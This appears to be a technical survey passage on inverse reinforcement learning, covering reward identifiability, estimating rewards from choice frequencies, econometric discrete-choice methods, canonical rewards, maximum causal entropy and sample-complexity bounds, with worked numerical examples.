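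Lazzati and colleagues propose to score individual rewards instead, by the shortfall in the expert's return that their later *Reward Compatibility* bounds from recorded data. If J*(r) is the best possible expected return under r and J_E(r) the expert's, the shortfall is

J*(r) − J_E(r).

The feasible set, defined by expected return from the start, contains exactly the rewards with a shortfall of zero. It excludes all others, whether or not they are nearly compatible. In the four-state example, with no reward in s0, the rewards (0.6, 0.5, 0.8) and (0, 1, 1) are both excluded. Under the first, the expert earns 0.6 and the best possible return is 0.65, so the shortfall is 0.05. Under the second, the expert earns 0 and the best possible return is 1, so the shortfall is 1.

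The score also solves the problem of the exceptional state. Under θ = 1, an expert who takes the wrong action in one state out of 1,000 loses 2 there, so its shortfall is 0.002. An observer who misses that state and estimates a shortfall of zero is off by only 0.002. Missing mass has a similarly small effect in imitation, but missing this state moved the feasible set by 1.

An observer can estimate J_E(r) by averaging returns over the recorded runs, and J*(r) by exploring the environment and then planning for r. The algorithm CATY-IRL uses these two estimates to classify rewards as compatible or not, and it doesn't assume that the observer knows the expert's policy. With finitely many states, it matches the lower bound for exploration up to logarithmic factors. In linear environments, its sample complexity doesn't depend on the number of states.

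In these bounds, ε is the error in the expected return, while in the bounds for the feasible set it was the error in each entry of the reward. An observer who estimated the feasible set to reach accuracy ε in returns would need accuracy of order ε/H in the rewards, which multiplies the number of samples by H².

The score depends on the scale of the reward, because dividing a reward by 100 also divides its shortfall by 100. The reward (0, 0.01, 0.01) favours exactly the states the expert avoided, yet its shortfall is only 0.01, less than that of (0.6, 0.5, 0.8). A threshold for the shortfall is therefore meaningful only if the observer first puts the candidate rewards on a common scale. The all-zero reward still gets a perfect score.

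## Turning the frequencies of an expert's choices into rewards

When the expert is soft-optimal, every compatible reward contains the term λ log π(a|s), so the observer needs to know how often the expert takes each action. The observer has only counts from the recordings to estimate log π(a|s), which is hard when π(a|s) is small.

### One hundred choices

Suppose there is one state, with two actions a and b that both lead back to it, and λ = 1. The future is the same after either action, so the reward for a exceeds the reward for b by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a. An observer who records n choices can estimate p by the fraction that were a. The standard error of the estimated log-odds is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)).

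With n = 100 and p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.2. With p = 0.99, the true difference is 4.60 and the standard error is about 1.0. This figure understates the uncertainty, because the estimate can take only a few widely spaced values. If b appears once, the estimate is log 99 = 4.60. If it appears twice, the estimate is 3.89, and if it appears three times, 3.48. With probability 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, b never appears and the estimate is infinite. With p = 0.99, the observer would need about 2,500 choices to reduce the standard error to 0.2.

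The problem gets worse as the expert becomes more consistent. If the reward difference stays at 4.60 but λ falls to 0.5, the expert takes b only about once in 9,900 choices.

### Smoothing and pooling

One remedy is to add a small number to both counts before computing the odds. If the observer adds ½, the estimates for zero, one and two appearances of b become 5.30, 4.19 and 3.67. These are all finite, but the estimate averages 4.43 over all possible samples, which is 0.17 too low. Adding 1 instead reduces the estimate's standard deviation from 0.72 to 0.50, but its average is then 0.56 too low. The root-mean-square error is about 0.75 either way.

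When b is missing from the sample, the recordings show only that b is rare, and the smoothed estimate depends almost entirely on the number the observer added. Adding 0.01 to each count would give 9.21 instead of 5.30.

*Clipping* sets a floor under the estimated probabilities, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) suggests for values close to zero. The effect of a fixed floor, unlike that of added counts, doesn't shrink as the sample grows. With a floor of 0.05, the log-odds can't exceed log 19 = 2.94, so the estimate stays at least 1.65 too low however many choices the observer records.

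The observer can also use data from other states by fitting a *policy class*, a family of policies in which similar states have similar action probabilities. If 50 states share the same log-odds and each supplies 100 choices, the standard error of the estimated log-odds at p = 0.99 falls to 0.14. But if p is 0.99 in half of the states and 0.90 in the other half, and the class doesn't allow for the difference, the estimate settles at about 2.84, while the true values are 4.60 and 2.20. More data will not reduce this modelling error.

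### The same problem in econometrics

Economists had been estimating rewards from choices for years before Ng and Russell's paper, using dynamic discrete choice models, which predict the same choices as the soft-optimal model. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) traces the main methods back to three papers.

Rust (1987) studied the replacement of bus engines. He assumed a reward with a few unknown parameters, such as the cost of a replacement, and estimated them by maximum likelihood. For each trial value of the parameters, his method solves the agent's entire planning problem and computes the probability of the recorded choices. An action missing from the sample does not produce an infinite value, because its probability comes from the model rather than from a count. Solving the planning problem again for every trial value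 becomes impractical when there are many states.

Hotz and Miller (1993) avoided the repeated planning. They used the fact that the odds between two actions give the difference between their Q-values. With λ = 1, the value of a state also follows from any one action b:

V(s) = Q(s,b) − log π(b|s).

An observer can therefore estimate the choice and transition probabilities first, use them to calculate what the future is worth to the agent, and then estimate the reward. This is much faster, but it again requires taking the logarithm of a count. If a rare action is missing from the data for one state, the error affects the estimated reward there and the estimated value of every state that leads to it.

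Magnac and Thesmar (2002) turned the inversion into an identification result. As Kang and colleagues state it, the choice probabilities determine the whole reward if the observer also knows γ, the transition probabilities, and the reward of one *anchor action* in each state. Let b be the anchor. Substituting its Q-value into the equation above gives

V(s) = r(s,b) − log π(b|s) + γE[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state after b. This is one linear equation for each state, with one unknown V(s) for each state, and it has a single solution because γ is less than 1. The rewards of the other actions follow from V. The known anchor rewards thus supply the n numbers that, by Cao and colleagues' count, the policy leaves free.

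In applied work the anchor is often an option such as doing nothing, whose reward the economist sets to zero. Kang and colleagues note that the optimal policy is the same whichever anchor is chosen and whatever reward it is given. The data therefore can't show whether the anchor's reward is right.

For example, suppose an agent moves between two rooms, A and B, by pressing one of two buttons. The left button always leads to A and the right button to B. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. The agent's true reward is 2.77 for each period in A and 0 for each period in B, whichever button it presses, so it presses left with probability 4/5 in both rooms. An observer makes the right button the anchor and sets its reward to 0 in both rooms. Solving the equations then gives a reward of 1.39 for pressing left in either room and no reward for being in A. The normalisation is false, because the agent receives 2.77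 when it presses right in A. But the two rewards imply the same choices, so the observer could not detect the mistake from any recording of the agent in these rooms.

### Classification, then regression

Recent methods keep Hotz and Miller's two stages but use standard machine-learning tools for each, so they can handle large state spaces without fixing a reward formula in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* presents one such method, GenPQR, which replaces the anchor action with a more general normalisation. The observer chooses a reference policy ν and sets the average reward under ν in each state s to a known number g(s). An anchor action is the special case in which ν always picks the same action.

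The first stage is classification. Any method that predicts the expert's action from the state, with probabilities, yields an estimate of log π(a|s). The second stage solves

Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s′,a′)],

where ν chooses the next action a′. This is the ordinary equation for the value of following ν when the reward is log π − g. The observer can solve it by repeated regression: start with Q = 0, compute the right-hand side for each recorded transition, fit a function of the state and action to the results, and use that function as the new Q.

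If Q_ν(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions of ν, the reward is

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Q_ν(s) + g(s).

Averaging this expression over the actions of ν gives g(s), as the normalisation requires. Substituting the equation for Q gives log π(a|s) − Q_ν(s) + γE[Q_ν(s′)], which is the general form of a compatible reward with f = −Q_ν.

The error bound for GenPQR weights each error in the reward by how often the expert takes that action. The bound grows with 1/(1 − γ) and with the largest ratio of ν(a|s) to π(a|s), so the reference policy should favour actions that the expert often takes. In the one-state example, for instance, if the observer sets the reward of the rare action b to 0, the whole error of about 1.0 falls on a, which the expert takes 99 per cent of the time, and the weighted root-mean-square error is about 1.0. Setting the reward of a to 0 instead moves the same error to b and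 reduces the weighted error to 0.1.

In simulations, GenPQR did better than DeepPQR, an earlier method by Geng and colleagues (2020) that estimates part of the solution only from transitions that follow the anchor action. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. Raising the number of actions from 5 to 40, still with 2,500 trajectories, left far fewer examples of the anchor. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The anchor's true reward was zero in all of these comparisons, so the results concern estimation and not the choice of normalisation.

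Kang and colleagues combine the two stages into one. They search for a function Q that minimises the sum of the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices and the squared violation of the Bellman equation at the anchor action. The second term fixes the overall level of the Q-values in each state, which behavioural cloning leaves undetermined because it minimises only the first term.

This approach doesn't require a model of the transitions, but it has to correct for a bias. The Bellman equation involves an average over next states, and each recorded transition contains only one. Squaring the violation of the equation for that single next state would add the variance of the outcome to the error, which would favour Qs that make outcomes look less variable than they are. Kang and colleagues remove this variance by writing the second term as the result of an inner maximisation, and they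 alternate between improving the solutions to the inner and outer problems. They prove that the procedure converges to the correct Q even when the reward isn't linear in known features. The statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N recorded transitions.

### Confidence intervals without a normalisation

In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus show that the difference in value between two policies is the same under every compatible reward, provided that the environment and γ stay the same. Switching from one compatible reward to another changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the change cancels. In the two rooms, starting from A, always pressing left is worth 2.77 more than always pressing right under both the true reward and the one with the false anchor. An observer can therefore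 use log π(a|s) as the reward when comparing policies.

An estimate still needs a margin of error. Flexible classifiers and regressions smooth their fits, and the resulting bias can be as large as the sampling noise or larger, so a confidence interval that ignores it will be in the wrong place. Van der Laan and colleagues add a correction. To value a target policy, they average the estimated V over the starting states, and then add the average over all recorded steps of

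ρ(s)[w(log π̂(a|s) + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)) + w − 1].

Here π̂ is the estimated expert policy, w is the target policy's probability for the recorded action divided by π̂(a|s), and ρ(s) adjusts for how often the target policy would visit the state compared with how often it appears in the recordings. The term in round brackets corrects errors in Q, as in ordinary policy evaluation with observed rewards. The term w − 1 corrects errors in the reward. If π̂ is too low for an action that the target policy often takes, the estimated reward log π̂ is also too low. But the expert takes that action more often than π̂ predicts, so w averages more than 1 and the correction raises the estimate.

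With this correction, errors in the separate fits affect the final estimate mostly through products of two small numbers. If the error in log π̂ shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of trajectories, and the other fits meet similar conditions, the final estimate is approximately normal with a standard error proportional to 1/√n. No regular estimator has a smaller standard error in large samples. In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy, and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an agent that adapts to a new set of options. Across sample sizes from 2,500 to 10,000, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 90 to 97 per cent of trials.

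The theory assumes that every action probability exceeds some positive constant, which excludes the worst cases of the rare-action problem. With 100 choices and p = 0.99, the ratio w is so unstable that the correction could do more harm than good.

Van der Laan and colleagues also reanalysed data of the kind Hotz and Miller had used, on the contraceptive choices of 2,104 couples. They estimated what would happen if sterilisation were not an option. With γ = 0.95, expected discounted births changed by −0.004, with an interval from −0.019 to 0.011. In the model, most couples who would have chosen sterilisation switched to temporary contraception.

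A second application, to 731 episodes of illness among employed people, shows that such intervals do not account for error in the assumed discount factor γ. Each day a person chose whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor, and the normalisation set the reward of working without seeing a doctor to zero. With γ = 0.90, the estimated reward at the start of an illness for staying at home without seeing a doctor was 0.18, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.43. With γ = 0.99, the estimate from the same data was 0.86, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.37. Each interval measures only the sampling noise for its assumed value of γ.

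### One canonical reward

Belomestny and colleagues choose a reward by a mathematical rule that requires no anchor. They first estimate the expert's policy by penalised maximum likelihood. From a class of policies in which every action has probability at least α, they select the one that minimises

−(1/N) Σ log π(a_t|s_t) + penalty(π),

where the sum runs over the N recorded choices and the penalty discourages complicated policies. The floor α keeps the logarithms finite, at the price of the bias that clipping causes if the expert takes some action less often than that.

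Then, from all the rewards compatible with the estimated policy, they select the smallest one, in the sense of least squares. They choose the function f that minimises

E[(λ log π(a|s) + f(s) − γE[f(s′)])²],

where the outer expectation is over the states and actions that the expert visits in the long run. The compatible rewards form a flat set, like a plane in ordinary space, and the chosen reward is its closest point to zero. There is exactly one such point. Belomestny and colleagues call it the *canonical* reward.

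Finding the closest point is a projection, and a projection never makes an error longer. An error in the estimated λ log π therefore doesn't grow on its way to the canonical reward, as long as the observer knows the transition probabilities and the expert's long-run distribution. Up to a constant, the expected squared error of the reward is at most

λ²(log(1/α) + 2)(Δ + Cτ/N).

Δ measures how far the best policy in the class is from the expert's, including that policy's penalty. C grows in proportion to the effective number of parameters in the class, up to logarithmic factors, and τ measures the dependence between steps.

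This bound depends on the floor only through its logarithm. In GenPQR's bound, the part due to policy estimation grows with one over the square root of the smallest action probability. Both bounds weight errors by how often the expert takes each action, which suggests that GenPQR's stronger dependence comes at least partly from the proof. In the one-state example, the estimated log-probability of an action with probability p has a squared error of about (1 − p)/(np), and the action has weight p. The weighted squared errors of the two actions add up to about 1/n, whatever p is.

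Because of the weighting, reward errors on rare actions have little effect on the bound. An error of 1.0 in the reward of an action that the expert takes 1 per cent of the time adds only 0.01 to the weighted squared error. But that error can still lead to very poor plans when the reward is used for a different agent, which might take the action often.

For continuous states, Belomestny and colleagues assume that the expert's Q-values vary smoothly with a state made up of d numbers. Let β be the degree of smoothness, roughly how many derivatives the Q-values have. The squared error then shrinks like N^(−2β/(2β+d)), apart from logarithms. With β = 2 and d = 2, halving the root-mean-square error takes 8 times as much data. With d = 12, it takes 256 times as much. (Rewards that are linear in known features escape this growth.)

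They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The bound applies to compatible rewards for which the observer knows f in advance. Resolving the ambiguity therefore would not improve the rate, because the difficulty lies in estimating the policy.

If the observer doesn't know the transition probabilities, they must estimate the projection too. Belomestny and colleagues represent the transitions with a limited number of basis functions and solve the resulting equations by small updates along a second, independent recording. Their guarantee for this version is much weaker. One of its terms includes the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 for γ = 0.9 and 100 million for γ = 0.99.

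### One long run

Van der Laan and colleagues assume many independent trajectories. They treat each whole trajectory as one observation when calculating standard errors, so steps within a trajectory may depend on each other. Belomestny and colleagues instead analyse a single long run, in which each step depends on the one before.

The *mixing time* τ measures the dependence between observations. After τ steps, the probabilities of each state and action are close to their long-run values, wherever the run started, and every further τ steps reduce the permitted difference by a factor of four. The error bound contains N/τ instead of the N that would appear if the observations were independent. A run of 10,000 steps with a mixing time of 100 therefore counts as roughly 100 independent observations.

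Dependence between steps matters because it affects which states the run visits. In any given state, the expert draws its choice from its policy independently of its earlier choices. In the one-state example, 100 consecutive choices are therefore exactly as informative as 100 choices from separate runs. But if an expert typically spends 500 steps in one part of the environment before moving to another, a run of 10,000 steps contains only about 20 stays, and it may miss some parts altogether.

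The method also requires that the starting state eventually stops affecting where the agent is likely to be. The four-state example violates this requirement because the agent stays forever in whichever of s1 and s3 it reaches. A single run, however long, contains at most one choice at s0 and one at s2, so the observer has to restart the agent many times to estimate the choice probabilities at those states.

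### Canonical does not mean true

Belomestny and colleagues acknowledge that the least-squares step selects one representative of the compatible rewards and doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the two-room example, the canonical reward splits the agent's preference into 0.55 for being in A and 1.11 for pressing left, even though the agent has no preference between the buttons themselves. The least-squares rule gives pressing left a reward because spreading the preference over both parts makes the sum of squares smaller.

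Suppose someone now rewires the buttons so that left leads to B and right leads to A. The table shows how often an agent with each reward would go to A.

| Reward | Extra for being in A | Extra for pressing left | Moves to A after rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2.77 | 0 | 80% |
| Right button as anchor, set to 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 20% |
| Canonical least-squares reward | 0.55 | 1.11 | 30% |

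Before the rewiring, all three rewards predict 80 per cent. With unlimited recordings from the original rooms, Belomestny and colleagues' estimator would converge to the canonical reward, and its predictions for the new wiring would be wrong by 50 percentage points. Their bounds guarantee that the estimate is close to the canonical reward, but don't limit how far the canonical reward is from the true one.

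The canonical reward also averages zero over the expert's long-run behaviour, because adding a constant to f shifts the reward equally everywhere, and the squared reward is smallest when its average is zero. An observer therefore cannot use the canonical reward to tell whether the agent is well off or badly off.

A normalisation can be estimated from data instead of chosen by convention. GenPQR's final experiment adds a second data set, which records the states that similar agents visited and the outcomes they received, but not their actions. These outcomes give the average reward in each state under the expert's policy, which GenPQR can use as its normalisation. With 20 actions and 5,000 trajectories of outcomes, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with only the choice data and a correct anchor action. With 100 trajectories of outcomes, the two versions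 were about equally accurate.

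## How fast reward parameters are learned as demonstrations accumulate

Belomestny and colleagues' data requirement grows quickly with the dimension of the state, but rewards that are weighted sums of known features avoid this growth. Suppose the reward is r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where φ contains d features, and the expert is soft-optimal for some weights θ. We can then ask how far the estimated weights are from θ after n recorded runs. In this section, a run lasts T steps without discounting, β is the weight of the entropy bonus (called λ above), and H is a matrix, not the length of a run.

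### Maximum causal entropy

Abbeel and Ng looked for a policy with the same feature expectations as the expert's, but many policies may match them. Under the principle of maximum entropy, we choose the most random one. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) justifies this choice with game theory, showing that the most random distribution minimises the expected log loss when an adversary can pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data.

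The entropy has to be *causal entropy*, which adds up the randomness of the agent's choices in each state and leaves out the randomness of the environment. Suppose two actions have equal reward, but one always leads to the same state and the other leads to either of two states with equal probability. A policy that maximised the entropy of whole trajectories would take the second action two times in three, because the environment's randomness adds to the entropy. If an expert took each action half the time, an observer using that model would wrongly infer that the second action's reward was lower by β log 2. An observer using causal entropy would correctly infer that the rewards were equal.

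The matching problem has an equivalent form in which the unknowns are the weights. Let μ(π) be the column of feature expectations under policy π, and μ_E the expert's. The best value that any policy can reach under θ, including the entropy bonus, is

J*(θ) = max over π of [θ·μ(π) + β × causal entropy of π],

and the observer chooses θ to minimise

L(θ) = J*(θ) − θ·μ_E.

This is a min-max problem because the observer minimises L over the weights, and L contains J*, which is a maximum over the learner's policies. The gradient of L is μ(π_θ) − μ_E, where π_θ is the soft-optimal policy for θ. If the learner's expectation for some feature is lower than the expert's, a gradient descent step raises that feature's weight. At the minimum, the two sets of feature expectations are equal. J* is a maximum of functions that are linear in θ, so L is convex and every local minimum is global. With recorded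 runs, the observer replaces μ_E with the sample average.

### Likelihood and luck

The observer could instead choose the weights that make the expert's recorded choices most probable. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper of May 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out how the two methods are related. For a soft-optimal policy, −β log π(a|s) = V(s) − r(s,a) − E[V(s′)]. Adding this up along a run τ with feature totals φ(τ) gives

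−β Σ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) = J*(θ) − θ·φ(τ) + Σ [V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})]].

The left-hand side is the maximum likelihood loss, and the first two terms on the right are the min-max loss for that run. The last sum adds up the agent's luck in each transition, meaning how much better the state it reached was than the average state its action could have led to. The sum also includes the luck of the starting state.

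Luck from random starts and transitions averages to zero, so with unlimited data both methods' objectives have the same minimum. If the start and every transition are deterministic, the two methods also agree on any finite sample. Under random dynamics, the luck in a finite sample doesn't cancel, and it depends on θ through V, so the estimates differ.

The min-max estimate can be much noisier than the maximum likelihood estimate. Suppose an expert makes a single choice between action a, which leads to a good state with probability 0.6, and action b, which leads there with probability 0.4. The only feature is being in the good state, its true weight is 0 and β = 1, so the expert takes each action half the time. After 1,000 runs, the share of runs that end in the good state has a standard error of 0.016. Raising the weight by 1 raises the predicted share by only 0.01, so the min-max estimate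 of the weight has a standard error of about 1.6. The share of runs in which the expert took a has the same standard error of 0.016, but raising the weight by 1 raises the predicted share by 0.05, so the maximum likelihood estimate has a standard error of about 0.32. The min-max method needs 25 times as many runs here to reach the same precision, because it estimates the weight from outcomes that depend partly on chance in the environment rather than from the expert's actions.

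Maximum likelihood has its own drawback when transitions are random, because its loss is not always convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this with an example that has two states, x and y, and two steps. The run starts in x, where action a leads to y and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. At the second step, a earns θ_x in x and θ_y in y, and b earns nothing. In the only observed run, the expert took b, landed in y and took a. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at (θ_x, θ_y) = (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2), but 1.64 halfway between them. A convex function can't be higher in the middle than at both ends, so an algorithm that only moves downhill may not reach the best weights. Nobody knows whether any method is both as accurate as maximum likelihood and efficient to compute when transitions are random.

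A random starting state does not by itself make maximum likelihood non-convex. If everything after the start is deterministic, maximum likelihood is the same as the min-max method with the recorded starting states in place of the true starting distribution, so it is convex.

### Curvature and what it identifies

The matrix H of second derivatives of L measures how strongly the learner's feature expectations respond to a change in the weights. If the environment and the starting state are deterministic, H is the covariance matrix of the feature totals φ(τ) under the learner's policy, divided by β. If the dynamics are random, H includes only the variation that comes from the agent's choices.

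Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the curvature in a direction is zero exactly when moving the weights in that direction leaves the probability of every run unchanged, as potential shaping does. These directions are the same for every θ, so they depend on the environment and the features, not on the expert's preferences.

In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, zero curvature means that some combination of features has the same total in every run. In the four-state example, the indicators of the four states add up to T in every run, and the indicator of s0 alone always totals 1. The curvature is therefore zero in the directions that add a constant to all the weights or change only the reward in s0. As we saw, neither change affects the expert's choices. The observer can remove such directions beforehand and estimate only the rest.

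### Squared error of order 1/n

Let θ* be the weights that minimise L with unlimited data, and let θ̂ be the estimate from n independent runs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the error by

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ*),

which weights a mistake in each direction by the curvature there. Classical large-sample theory says that the average of this quantity over data sets approaches d*/n, where the *effective dimension* d* is the trace of ΣH⁻¹ and Σ is the covariance matrix of the expert's feature totals.

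Replacing the expert's true feature expectations with their sample average adds −θ·Δ to the loss, where Δ is the error in the average. This term is linear in θ, so it doesn't change the loss's curvature. Near its minimum the loss is approximately quadratic with curvature H, so the added term moves the minimum by about H⁻¹Δ. The error as defined above is then about ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ. Since Δ has covariance Σ/n, its average is about tr(ΣH⁻¹)/n.

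If the expert is soft-optimal for some weights in the class and the environment is deterministic, Σ equals βH, so d* = βd. Random dynamics add variance to Σ but not to H, which makes d* larger. In the example with a single choice, d = 1 and d* = 25.

To turn this into a guarantee for finite n, one has to show that the loss really is close to quadratic over the distance by which its minimum moves. The authors do so by bounding the third derivative of J* by a multiple of the second. Over a distance of β/A in the weights, the curvature can then change by at most a factor of e, where A bounds how far a run's feature totals can deviate from their expected value because of the agent's choices. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error is at most a constant times

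d* log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(hn²),

where B is the greatest possible length of a run's feature totals and h is the smallest curvature in any direction.

This holds only once n is large enough. In the deterministic, correctly specified case, n must exceed a constant times B²d log(1/δ)/(βh), which is at least of order d². A second version of the theorem holds for any n, but multiplies the error by a factor that grows with the permitted size of the weights.

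The theorem also requires that the observer can compute J*, which takes knowledge of the dynamics. Unlike an earlier result by the same authors, it doesn't require the expert to visit every state often. It also doesn't require the model of the expert to be correct. If no weights in the class reproduce the expert's behaviour, the estimate converges to the best-fitting weights θ*, which may bear little relation to what the expert cares about. Even a perfect fit doesn't prove that the weights are right, because a wrong β rescales them all without changing the predicted behaviour.

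No method can improve on the rate. For any small neighbourhood of possible weights and large enough n, every estimation method has a squared error of at least cβd/n on some expert in the neighbourhood, with probability at least one half. The proof places at least 8^d experts in the neighbourhood. Their weights are far enough apart that a more accurate estimate would tell them apart, but their behaviour is so similar that n runs don't contain enough information to do so. When the environment is deterministic, the bound matches the upper bound in its dependence on β, d and n. The constant c in the proof is only about 0.00014, so the bound describes how the error scales rather than its actual size.

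### Ten weights and a thousand runs

Suppose d = 10, β = 1 and n = 1,000, the environment is deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for some weights in the class. The large-sample formula then gives an expected squared error of about βd/n = 0.01. With the constants in its proof, the finite-sample theorem for large n applies only from about 30,000 runs for ten features and 95 per cent confidence, even if the curvature is equal in all directions. At that point, it guarantees that the error is at most about 37 times the average.

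The meaning of 0.01 for a single weight depends on the curvature. Suppose each run has ten steps with two possible actions at each, and feature i is 1 if the expert takes the first action at step i. Weight i is then the log-odds of the first action at step i, and its curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that action.

| Probability of the first action | Curvature | Standard error of the weight | Contribution to the squared error |
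|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.32 | 0.001 |

Each weight contributes 0.001 to the total, whatever its curvature. The estimate of the third weight is five times less certain than that of the first, but the norm scales its squared error by a factor 25 times smaller. The total would still be 0.01 if all ten probabilities were 0.99, so it doesn't show how accurately any particular weight is estimated.

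In the table, weak curvature comes from rare actions, but it can also come from correlated features, even when every action is common. Suppose two features, such as driving slowly and keeping to the right, each have a variance of 0.25 across runs and a correlation of 0.98, as might be true in practice. The curvature is 0.495 along the direction that raises both weights equally and 0.005 along the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. After 1,000 runs, the standard errors in these directions are 0.045 and 0.45. The observer can therefore estimate accurately how much the driver likes the combination, but can hardly tell how much of that preference belongs to each feature.

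The norm is appropriate for reproducing the expert's behaviour in the same environment, because weakly curved directions hardly affect that behaviour. Under new dynamics, the two features might no longer vary together, and the error in the difference between their weights would then matter.

### What improved on the earlier bounds

If the squared error is of order 1/n, the error in the weights shrinks like 1/√n, as it generally does for sample averages, so making it ten times smaller still takes a hundred times as many runs. The improvement is in the *excess loss*, L(θ̂) − L(θ*). Earlier analyses, including those in Syed and Schapire's work and *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, gave bounds of order 1/√n on quantities of this kind, and those bounds also grew with the square of the run length.

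The excess loss is at most (θ̂ − θ*)·Δ, where Δ is the error in the feature averages. Both factors shrink like 1/√n, so their product shrinks like 1/n, and making the excess loss ten times smaller takes ten times as many runs. The slow rate can come from bounding the excess loss by the largest gap between the sample loss and the true loss anywhere in the class. That gap is as large as Δ, so it shrinks only like 1/√n, and making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs.

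The excess loss divided by β equals the increase in the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the expert's runs to the learner's, compared with the best weights in the class. The KL divergence is the average, over the expert's runs, of the log of the ratio between a run's probability under the expert's policy and its probability under the learner's. In the case with ten weights, the increase is about d/(2n) = 0.005. If the divergence were that size, someone who saw one whole run could guess correctly whether it came from the expert or the learner at most 52.5 per cent of the time.

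### When the learner's side is a sample too

The gradient μ(π_θ) − μ_E contains two expectations. More demonstrations improve the estimate of μ_E, but an observer who doesn't know the dynamics must also estimate μ(π_θ) from sampled runs, and μ(π_θ) changes whenever θ does. Running reinforcement learning again for each new θ takes a lot of computation.

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to reuse a single set of runs. They start from a baseline policy, which produces each run τ with some probability Q(τ). Among all distributions over runs that match the expert's feature totals to within a tolerance, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from Q, also known as relative entropy. The answer is

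P(τ) ∝ Q(τ) exp(θ·φ(τ)),

so the reward makes some runs more probable than they were under the baseline and others less. The tolerance comes from Hoeffding's inequality and can be wide. With 10 demonstrations of 40 steps, γ = 0.99 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives 13 for a feature whose discounted total can't exceed about 34.

To estimate the feature expectations under P, the observer collects runs with any policy that tries all the actions and gives each run the weight

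w(τ) = [u(τ)/q(τ)] exp(θ·φ(τ)),

where u(τ) and q(τ) are the probabilities of the run's actions under the baseline and the sampling policy. The estimate is the weighted average of φ(τ). The transition probabilities would appear in both the target and the sampling distribution, so they cancel, and the observer never has to know them. When θ changes, the observer only recalculates the weights.

The drawback is extra noise when a few runs have most of the weight, and more demonstrations don't reduce this noise. Suppose the observer samples from the baseline policy, and the total reward θ·φ(τ) is roughly normally distributed across the sampled runs, with standard deviation s. Then N runs are equivalent to about N/exp(s²) equally weighted ones. With s = 2, 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 180, and with s = 3, to about one.

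*Guided cost learning*, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, addresses the problem by updating the sampling policy after each change to the reward. Each update moves the policy towards behaviour that earns more under the new reward, so new runs come from the region where the weights are large. The method also replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network, so the theorem above does not apply to it.

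The distribution P is also flawed when transitions are random. Suppose an action wins or loses with equal probability, winning has a weight of 2, and losing has none. P then assigns an 88 per cent probability to winning after that action, although the chance is 50 per cent under any policy. P treats the random outcome as if the agent chose it. Using causal entropy avoids this error, which does not arise in deterministic environments.

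Boularias and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, using 10 demonstrations and three features: crossing the finish line, leaving the track and a constant. They judged each inferred reward by computing the best policy for it under the true dynamics. The rewards from their method led to nearly optimal driving. So did those from a maximum-entropy method that first estimated the transition probabilities, although the researchers gave that method the list of possible next states. A method that copied the expert's action from the nearest demonstrated states needed about 100 demonstrations to drive optimally.

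On a 50 × 50 grid with random starting positions, the estimated transition model was inaccurate, and the maximum-entropy method failed to learn that the goal was valuable. The relative-entropy method inferred a reward similar to the true one from 10 demonstrations and 10 additional runs with random actions. A few demonstrations can therefore be enough when the features are right, but the experiments always used 10 demonstrations for both methods, so they don't measure how the error falls as demonstrations accumulate.

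### When a reward model needs fewer demonstrations than cloning

Behavioural cloning needs neither the dynamics nor a reward, so inferring a reward is worthwhile only if it has some advantage over cloning. One supposed advantage was that it avoids cloning's compounding errors. In Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case, the loss from cloning grows with the square of the run length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that for a deterministic expert, this growth comes from learning a separate policy for every step.

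They study cloning by maximum likelihood over a class of M policies that includes the expert's. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and G and the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ the clone's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most

8G log(2M/δ)/n.

The run length T doesn't appear in the bound. It matters only if longer runs offer more reward or if the policy class has to grow with T, as it does when each step has its own policy. With 100 states, 50 steps, two actions, a reward of up to 1 per step and one policy for all steps, the bound falls to 5 after about 5,800 runs. Rajaraman and colleagues' bound for separate policies required about 22,000 runs.

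The proof counts runs in which the clone and the expert disagree, instead of counting individual mistakes. The two behave identically until they first disagree on an action, so a run is equally likely to contain a disagreement whichever of them is in control. Such a run loses at most G in total reward, however many mistakes follow. Maximum likelihood on the expert's runs directly bounds the probability of such a run.

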